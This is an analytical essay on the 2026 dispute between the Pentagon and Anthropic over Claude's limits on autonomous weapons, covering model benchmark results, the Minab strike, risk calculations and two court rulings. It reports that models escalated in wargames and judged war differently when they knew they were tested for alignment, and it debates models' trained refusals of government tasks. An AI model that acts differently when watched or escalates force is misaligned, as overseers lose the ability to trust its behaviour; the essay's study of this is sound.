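| Model | Recommendations that obeyed the law | Decision quality in open or desert terrain (0 to 1) | Decision quality in cities (0 to 1) |
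| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.0% | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 88.5% | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.0% | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 82.2% | 0.85 | 0.64 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, a small model | 31.0% | 0.33 | 0.11 |

A score of 92% is good for an adviser whose work an officer checks, but it would be terrible for a weapon acting alone. If the errors were independent, a model with that score would have about a 57% chance of breaking the law at least once in ten such decisions. Disproportionate force was the most common violation, followed by attacks on protected sites.

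The small models matter because they can run on a computer near the fighting, with no link to a data centre. Li and colleagues ran them on a gaming laptop and set a five-second limit for each decision. At full precision, the models took about half a minute and almost never met the limit. Compressed versions were faster but still met it in fewer than 15% of scenarios, and Llama's legal score fell from 31.0% to 7.5%. The larger models broke the law less often when they reasoned step by step, but that would also take time.

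The grading is flawed because the three language models that applied the lawyers' checklists were among the nine being tested, so they graded their own answers as well as the other models'.

Neither Payne's games nor Jensen and colleagues' questions tested people on the same tasks under the same pressure, so they can't show whether q is higher than q₀. Jensen and colleagues noted that an earlier study did compare models with national security experts, in a simulated war between the United States and China, and found that the models could be more aggressive.

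Some of this behaviour is easy to change. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) revisited an earlier wargame in which every model was prone to sudden escalation, and substantially reduced the escalation with two simple, non-technical interventions. That weakens the case for a permanent ban based on how a model behaves with its ordinary settings. It also means that a model's reliability depends partly on who writes its instructions, and the supplier may not be the one writing them on classified networks.

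### The school in Minab

The strike on the school in Minab, on the first day of the air campaign in Iran, shows how much harm a wrong target can cause. Klare put the number of dead at more than 170, while a UN mission reported 157, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

Amodei said in June that he didn't know what role Claude had played in the strike (The Next Web, 2026). He also said the use hadn't broken Anthropic's policies, since a person made the final decision. Anthropic's limits would therefore not have prevented the strike even if everyone had obeyed them.

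Other accounts disagree about AI's role. In March, people who spoke to Semafor blamed human error, not AI. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude doesn't create targets directly but works with Maven to identify points of interest. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg later reported that Maven had recommended the site. The Pentagon had still not published its inquiry by late October.

There is more agreement about the data. The United States had once classified the building as a naval facility. An analyst noted in 2019 that it had changed, but nobody involved in the strike saw the note, according to a Los Angeles Times report that The Decoder summarised. 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of American press reports, says the analyst had put the note in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database. It also says investigators found that some Central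 Command staff relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag outdated information. Palantir replied that it wasn't responsible for the underlying data or for finding gaps in the intelligence.

If that account is right, human approval did little to lower q, because the approvers assumed the software had already checked. Patriot crews had trusted their software in much the same way.

Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *Targeting Overhaul* (2026). A model that compares a target file with recent satellite pictures could catch this kind of mistake. That use might lower q, and a limit that blocked it could lead to deaths, but neither of Anthropic's two limits appears to block it.

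### The reliability argument and the reply

Anthropic's case concerns a much narrower use, fully autonomous weapons. Amodei's main objection is that, without proper oversight, such systems "cannot be relied upon to exercise the critical judgment" that professional troops show every day, as he wrote in a statement quoted by Fortune. In a CBS News interview excerpted by the newsletter Natural 20, he gave friendly fire and shooting a civilian as examples of what could go wrong.

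The experiments support him, though they are limited. The best models gave worse advice in cities than in the desert, and several changed their answers or escalated under conditions that are common in war. Anthropic's claim is also more credible than praise would be, because the company was arguing that its own product wasn't good enough for a use that a large customer wanted to keep open. But Anthropic's published statement gave no failure rate and no threshold that a model would have to meet. Without a threshold, a limit based on today's unreliability can easily stay in place after models become reliable enough.

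Michael publicly answered Amodei by calling him "a liar" with a "God complex", Fortune reported. The Pentagon has a better reply. Its rules require it to test autonomous weapons before troops receive them, and its commanders are accountable for how they use them. If the tests go badly, officials can leave the weapon switched off. A supplier's ban therefore makes a difference only where the Pentagon has decided that the weapon would help. The ban improves matters only if the Pentagon is wrong more often than right in those cases, or if its mistakes do much more harm than its correct decisions do good.

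That is a strong argument when the military heeds its own tests, but Patriot's history gives reason to doubt that it will. The Army had reports of near misses from 1991. Hawley had warned it about the automatic mode in 1992, and a senior technical specialist on the later investigation told him that his paper had "predicted everything that happened". Crews still had the same kind of incidents in operational tests of later software. Lawfare, discussing the Minab strike, argued that the military already has the tools to use AI responsibly but needs the institutional commitment. But the Pentagon knows far more than Anthropic about the threats, the fallbacks and the consequences of a missed shot. Each side has part of the information needed for the break-even calculation, and who should make the judgement is a separate question.

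Opponents may also accept more risk. Suppose the drones attacking the outpost coordinate without waiting for people, and the crew's chance of stopping them by hand falls from 40% to 10%. The limit then does more harm than good until q reaches 13.5%, rather than 6%. Amodei accepted part of this when he wrote that fully autonomous weapons may prove critical. The enemy's choices raise the error rate worth tolerating, but they don't make an American weapon any better at recognising American aircraft, so testers still have to find out whether its error rate is low enough.

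### Newer models

Li and colleagues ran their tests in January and February 2026, with Opus 4.6 as the newest Claude, and by June Anthropic had Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Models have improved so quickly that error rates on the same questions are probably lower now. The gap between Llama-3.2-3B and Opus suggests how much better a more capable model can do.

Progress on general benchmarks still doesn't show that a model is fit to control a weapon. Much of the most visible progress has been in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer. In combat, no computer can check whether a truck is carrying gunmen or a family. A weapon also includes sensors, radio links and a crew. A more intelligent model might have questioned the false track in Iraq, but it would still have depended on the same radar and identification system.

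*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), a military benchmark that measured legal and moral risk in a simulated crisis, cautioned that its results compare models and don't directly predict how they, or versions adapted for military use, would really behave. It didn't simulate random events or uncertain information. Being tested may also change how models respond. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026) had 20 models judge 32 versions of a decision to go to war, ten times in each of two conditions, and found that their judgments changed when they were tested for alignment.

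A test of fitness would need the same realistic conditions as a test of refusals. It would also have to use the weapon's own sensors, measure all four chances in the break-even formula, and include crews doing the same job by hand for comparison. The longer the weapon will be switched on, the more trials the test needs. In the example with a crew as the fallback, 50 simulated attacks without a wrong shot would be enough to show, with 95% confidence, that q was below 6%. A weapon left on for a month under a busy sky needs a much lower error rate. To show with the same confidence that it would fire at no more than one friendly aircraft in 41,000 flights, testers would need about 123,000 simulated flights without a mistake.

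## What the courts decided, and who should weigh the risk

Even if a limit on an AI model puts some soldiers at risk, the government may be able to address that risk without making the supplier drop the limit or leave. Congress accounted for this in both of the statutes that Hegseth used against Anthropic, which required him to determine in writing that excluding the company was necessary to protect national security and that "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available".

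### From a risk to an exclusion

Cheaper measures remove part of the risk, and exclusion deserves credit only for reducing what remains. Let L be the expected harm from lost tools once the military has taken the cheaper measures, L′ the expected harm with a replacement supplier and the same measures, and C the harm done by switching. Exclusion helps only if

L − L′ > C

In the invented example used earlier, troops lose the tool in 1 of every 200 urgent operations. If a second model, already installed, works in four out of five of those cases, troops go without help in 1 operation in 1,000. The replacement supplier's model will also have refusals and outages, so suppose that with the same backup it leaves troops without help in 1 operation in 1,250. Exclusion then prevents one loss in every 5,000 urgent operations, but an official who compared it with doing nothing would credit it with preventing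 21 in the same number of operations.

The risk calculation changes if the supplier wants to do harm. Ordinary failures affect important and unimportant tasks alike, but a saboteur would choose the moment when a failure does the most damage and would try to get past the tests. The law therefore has good reason to treat sabotage differently from a disagreement over terms. Much of the litigation was about which of the two the Pentagon was facing.

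### Two statutes and two courts

Hegseth made a separate determination under each statute. They look alike, but the differences mattered in court:

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Origin | A 2010 law about attacks on the Pentagon's systems | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Feared act | Sabotage, maliciously adding an unwanted function, or otherwise subverting a system | Sabotage, maliciously adding an unwanted function, extracting data, or otherwise manipulating a product |
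| Who must hear the reasons | Committees of Congress, including why milder measures wouldn't do | The supplier, who may respond, though an agency head can delay this for an urgent national security interest |
| Where a supplier can sue | An ordinary federal trial court | Only the federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit |

Two courts heard the same dispute because of the difference shown in the last row. Congress required every challenge under section 4713 to go directly to the D.C. Circuit and no other court. It made no such rule for section 3252, so Anthropic challenged that designation before Judge Lin in California, along with Trump's order to all agencies and Hegseth's ban on contractors doing business with the company. Anthropic had to win both cases to clear its name completely.

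The "supply-chain risk" label more typically goes to firms suspected of ties to hostile governments, according to *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* (Croxton, 2026). The Pentagon's 2012 instructions for the older law described the danger as sabotage or subversion by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements".

### The March injunction and the April order

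Lin acted first, issuing a preliminary injunction on 26 March, a temporary order restoring the situation as it stood on the morning of 27 February. She did not require the Pentagon to use Claude or stop it from moving to other suppliers. The government appealed but did not ask for an emergency suspension of her order, and both sides later agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit for similar relief from the other designation. The court refused on 8 April but agreed to hear the case quickly. In a passage that MeriTalk quoted, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of courts managing how the Pentagon obtains vital AI "during an active military conflict".

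In the order, the judges weighed who would suffer more during the wait, before ruling on whether the exclusion was lawful. The timing was also odd, because if the 38 days of air strikes on Iran began on 28 February, they ended on 6 April, two days before the order. The judges could hardly have assumed the fighting was over for good, but the argument that relied on an active campaign was weaker by September, when they gave their final ruling.

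After the two orders, contractors could not use Claude on Pentagon work, but civilian agencies could use it, and a defence company could use it for its other business.

Lin later pointed out that her injunction had been in effect for more than five months without the government identifying any harm from it. This is some evidence that the wider measures weren't protecting troops. It doesn't show much about whether the narrower exclusion was, because that exclusion stayed in force the whole time.

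### Lin's ruling of 27 August

Michael set out the core of the Pentagon's legal case in his memorandum of 2 March. He argued that by insisting on terms stricter than the law, Anthropic "seeks to grant itself an operational veto", and that this met the definition of a supply chain risk in section 3252.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California rejected that argument. Lin held that Congress had aimed the definition at covert acts and hacks, and that a company openly stating its contract terms is doing neither. Unlike a victim of sabotage, the buyer of an openly restricted product can see the restriction and plan around it or buy something else. "Veto" also fits the facts poorly, because someone with a veto can stop a particular operation, whereas Anthropic's terms ruled out two categories of use in advance.

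The government also argued that a company this hostile might resort to sabotage if it didn't get its way. It relied on Anthropic's public criticism and on the executive's question about the use of Claude in an operation. Lin found no "articulable basis" for expecting sabotage. She wrote that months of cordial negotiation would be a strange prelude to it, and that a supplier doesn't become a potential adversary by asking probing questions or stubbornly insisting on terms.

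She also thought the government's behaviour didn't match its stated fear. Hegseth had considered using the Defense Production Act, which would have treated Claude as essential. Michael was still trying to close a deal the day after the designation. In April the White House discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos. All this is strong evidence that officials didn't expect sabotage, but weaker evidence against the more modest worry about reliability, since a buyer can badly need a product and still distrust its terms.

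Lin found that Hegseth had merely repeated the statute's wording when he declared that no milder measures were reasonably available. Nothing in the record described one that officials had considered, and his six identical letters to congressional committees left out the discussion that the law requires. Michael later swore that the department had considered less restrictive options, but did not name any. He had also written the risk assessment while negotiating the contract, although the Pentagon's regulations give that job to the under secretary for intelligence. Michael said that a reorganisation in 2025 had moved the work to his office.

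The most obvious alternative was for the government to use its ordinary powers to stop buying Claude, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help with the move. The government replied that those powers wouldn't deal with Anthropic as a subcontractor. That is a fair concern, because the military got Claude through companies such as Palantir. Lin answered that Michael never mentioned it in his memorandum and that existing rules restrict subcontracts with companies the government has barred. But the rule she cited exempts commercial off-the-shelf products, and it applies only after the government has barred a company through a separate process. The Pentagon could perhaps have solved the problem by writing a condition into its contracts with Palantir and the others, and nobody in the record explained why that wouldn't work.

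Lin also held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its speech, and had denied the company a fair chance to respond beforehand. She found that this chance would have mattered because Michael's main fear rested on a misunderstanding of how the military had installed Claude, which Anthropic could easily have corrected.

Lin decided to cancel the designation and permanently bar the government from carrying out the wider measures, and she refused to delay the injunction by a week. However, she rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she ruled against the company on some claims involving agencies that had taken only interim steps or none. She also repeated that the Pentagon was "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice".

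### The D.C. Circuit's ruling of 25 September

Four weeks later the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation in a 2-1 vote. Katsas wrote the majority opinion, which Judge Neomi Rao joined, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

Katsas held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a risk under section 4713. In his opinion's opening summary, he relied on the restrictions trained into Claude, the tasks it had refused for government users, and officials' uncertainty after the dispute over an overseas operation. He did not need to find that Anthropic was planning anything.

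Whether the law allows an exclusion on that basis depends largely on the meaning of "otherwise manipulate". Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticised the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own words pointed to different threats. In its rehearing request, Anthropic complained that the majority's rule lets the secretary exclude any contractor "absent any evidence of hostility or bad motive", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

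The text supports arguments on both sides. Congress wrote "any person" in 2018, where the 2010 law has "an adversary", and it put "maliciously" before only one item on the list. A reader could reasonably conclude that the other items don't all require malice. In ordinary English, a company that trains a model to refuse certain tasks has manipulated how it works. But lawyers usually interpret a general phrase at the end of a list by the items before it, which here are sabotage, malicious functions and the extraction of data. Every developer shapes its product's behaviour by training it. If that counts as manipulation, Congress gave the secretary power to exclude any AI model that refuses anything, which would be a strange result from a law about tampering.

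Katsas deferred heavily to the executive. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, he reasoned that weighing the risks of a new technology was part of the secretary's responsibility and that Hegseth had stayed within his powers. Deference makes sense for a forecast about combat, since judges know much less about it than generals do, but less sense for the meaning of "manipulate", which is a legal question.

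The majority also accepted the Pentagon's procedure. The law normally gives a supplier a chance to respond before it is excluded, but Hegseth postponed that step, citing urgency. Katsas held that the Pentagon had notified Anthropic promptly and then let it contest the decision. On 4 June, three months after the exclusion took effect, Anthropic told the court that it had received the Pentagon's answer to its request for reconsideration.

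The urgency is hard to see, because the Pentagon gave itself about six months to remove Claude. If Claude was safe enough to keep through a 38-day air campaign, giving Anthropic a few weeks of notice would probably have added little danger. The D.C. Circuit had ruled in August, in a case about the Chinese technology company Hesai, that officials must normally let a company respond before they label it a security risk. Section 4713 differs because it expressly allows a delay, but only for an urgent interest.

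Henderson concluded that the statute did not authorise the exclusion, so she did not need to decide the free-speech question, according to Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026).

### Punishment for speech, or for a contract term?

The majority did reach it, and disagreed with Lin about why the Pentagon had acted. "The nub of this dispute was contractual," Katsas wrote. He pointed out that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, and the Pentagon had still given it a contract in July 2025. Officials kept negotiating even after Amodei published an essay in January 2026 calling for limits on AI weapons. They acted only when he refused the "all lawful uses" clause.

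Lin considered the same months and noted that the two limits were as old as the advocacy. The Pentagon had worked under them for two years, and no official had mentioned a supply chain risk until the dispute became public.

Both timelines fit the facts because Amodei refused the clause and criticized it in the same public statement on 26 February. The government acted against Anthropic the next day, so the timing can't show whether the refusal or the criticism provoked it. The judges therefore had to rely on what officials wrote. Lin gave weight to Michael's complaint about Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press", while Katsas treated Hegseth's insults as incidental to a demand for a contract term.

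Katsas's explanation is plausible but awkward for the Pentagon. The government's lawyers told Lin that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model regardless of the Pentagon's contractual rights. If so, signing the clause would not have removed that danger, so the clause can't have been essential for that purpose. Perhaps the Pentagon took Anthropic's refusal to sign as evidence of what the company would build into its models. That would reconcile the two positions, but Anthropic had openly given the same evidence of its intentions for two years.

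### How the rulings differ

The judges differed most over how much proof of a feared failure to require. Lin wanted a specific reason to expect interference. Katsas accepted uncertainty about whether Claude would perform as sufficient, given some earlier refusals. The statutes explain part of this difference, because it takes more to show that an "adversary" may commit sabotage than that "any person" may manipulate a product.

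Katsas's approach has an advantage in military matters, because an official who must wait for proof may have to wait for a failure in combat, and the first one could kill people. But a standard that requires only uncertainty would apply to every language model on the market, and the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than the others. A better test would be whether this supplier's model is more likely to fail than its replacement. The Pentagon could have tested the models side by side to find out, but neither court relied on such a comparison.

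The judges also differed on **whether a model's unpredictability makes its supplier a risk**. At the hearing in May, Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government, and Katsas worried about its unpredictability. Lin thought a trait shared by the whole industry could not justify singling out one company.

Under section 4713, the person must act "so as to" deny or disrupt the use of a product. Deliberately training a model never to help with a certain task fits those words fairly well. An accident in training that makes a model refuse a lawful question does not, since nobody meant to deny the soldier an answer. Yet accidental refusals may be the more common problem for troops. A law about supply chain threats is poorly suited to that problem, and testing deals with it better, whoever the supplier is.

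The rulings conflict less over the remedy than the headlines suggested. Both courts left the Pentagon free to drop Claude. Lin cancelled a designation made under one law and blocked the measures that reached beyond the Pentagon's systems. The D.C. Circuit upheld an exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain under another law. The government had already conceded that Hegseth had no legal basis for barring contractors from all commercial activity with Anthropic. The rulings do conflict over whether officials may attach a national security label to a supplier, and keep it out of other companies' Pentagon work, because it insists on its terms.

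Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures, including that label, would cost it between half and all of its defence-related revenue, and several billion dollars in 2026 alone. More than a hundred business customers contacted it with worries. Trade associations told Lin of "contracts terminated, partnerships frozen, workflows thrown into disarray". These claims come from interested parties, but the government offered little to contradict them. The label made soldiers safer only if it removed a risk that an ordinary switch of supplier would have left.

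The label may also make suppliers less honest. Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons. Companies that saw what followed might keep similar doubts to themselves. 38 AI workers warned Lin that the measures would discourage professional debate about the technology's dangers. The Pentagon needs to hear these doubts to judge whether a tool will work in combat.

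### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider its ruling, either before the same three judges or before the full court. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and conflicts with Lin's. According to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, the company warned that American companies could now be punished for refusing Pentagon demands.

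The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that had backed Anthropic in court, shares some of this concern. In *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the group argued that the ruling widens what can count as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of where they stand.

Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted on 20 November that the full court would probably take the case. He based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit had reversed rulings that favoured the executive. But three cases are a small sample, and the full court turns down most requests to take a case. The Clearinghouse still listed the case as ongoing in mid-November.

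### What neither court decided

Neither court found that Anthropic's limits had harmed an urgent operation. In the operation Katsas cited, officials became unsure about Claude, but that does not mean that Claude failed.

A court reviewing a decision like Hegseth's decides whether the law allowed it and whether the evidence in front of him could support it, not whether he was right. So "ample support" isn't an estimate of how often troops would lose the tool, and Lin's ruling doesn't guarantee that Claude would have worked when they needed it.

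The rulings also don't settle whether the two limits were wise or what Amodei said about calling the company in an emergency. Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act but chose the designation instead, so nobody has tested whether that law could force a company to supply a model without its restrictions. If it could, a supplier's refusal to change contract terms would matter much less in a real crisis, but a court order couldn't quickly remove restrictions trained into the model.

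### Who should set the limits

Some of the public argument was about who should have authority, which no estimate of risk can settle. Hegseth wrote that the commander-in-chief and the American people would determine the destiny of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". There are good reasons for this view. Voters can remove a president. Commanders will answer for the deaths whichever way a decision goes wrong, and they know far more about the operation than a supplier does.

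Allowing "all lawful uses" leaves the executive's own lawyers to decide what is lawful, often in secret. The people affected may never find out, and voters can't punish a use they don't know about. At Lin's hearing, the government's lawyer would not say whether ending a contract purely to stop criticism of the president would violate the First Amendment, which gives the public less reason to trust the law as the only limit.

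Suppliers have a simpler claim, since a company may decline to sell something and may know things about its product that the buyer doesn't. Amodei told Michael in January that his proposals came from understanding Claude's "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", and that he wasn't second-guessing the Pentagon's expertise in running operations. This argument works well for the weapons limit, which rests mostly on reliability, but less well for the surveillance limit. Anthropic made a technical argument that Claude might collect more about Americans than the user intended, but its main objection was that the law hasn't kept up with AI, which a software company has no special standing to decide for everybody else.

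The best argument against letting suppliers weigh the risk is that the military can come to depend on them. The Pentagon loses only a bid when a company declines a contract at the start. But a company that insists on its terms two years later, when staff have built their work around its model, has real leverage over a public decision, even if it never sought any. And if the few companies able to build the best models all adopted the same limit, it would bind the armed forces much as a statute does, though no legislator had voted for it. Long notice periods and a second supplier would remove most of the leverage while preserving a company's right to refuse.

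The D.C. Circuit's opinion lists 15 outside briefs supporting Anthropic, including one from former service secretaries and retired senior officers, and one supporting the Pentagon, from a fellow at the America First Policy Institute. This count doesn't measure wider opinion, and many of the briefs were about free speech or government power rather than combat. But they show that some experienced military people don't see a supplier's limits as a threat to command.

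Congress could settle the dispute, which neither the Pentagon nor Anthropic can do alone. A law against a particular use would bind every supplier and commander, and it would be compatible with an "all lawful uses" clause because that use would no longer be lawful. The Pentagon would have one rule to learn instead of a different one for each company, and Anthropic would not need a contract term prohibiting the use. Congress could include emergency exceptions in the same law.

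Congress has begun to set rules. The defence act for fiscal year 2026 requires the Pentagon to report waivers of its autonomous weapons review, and Senator Mark Kelly's provision in this year's defence bill is meant to keep people in charge of lethal force. Both concern the Pentagon's own conduct, and neither, as publicly described, settles whether a supplier may add its own limits.

Legislation is slow, though, and Congress can't foresee all the technology a law will apply to. Eight years after Congress passed the 2018 statute, judges were arguing over whether "manipulate" covers the way a company trains a language model, which few legislators can have had in mind. A law also has to be enforced. Section 3252 already required Hegseth to explain to Congress which milder measures he had considered. He didn't do so in his letters, and the committees evidently didn't ask for more.
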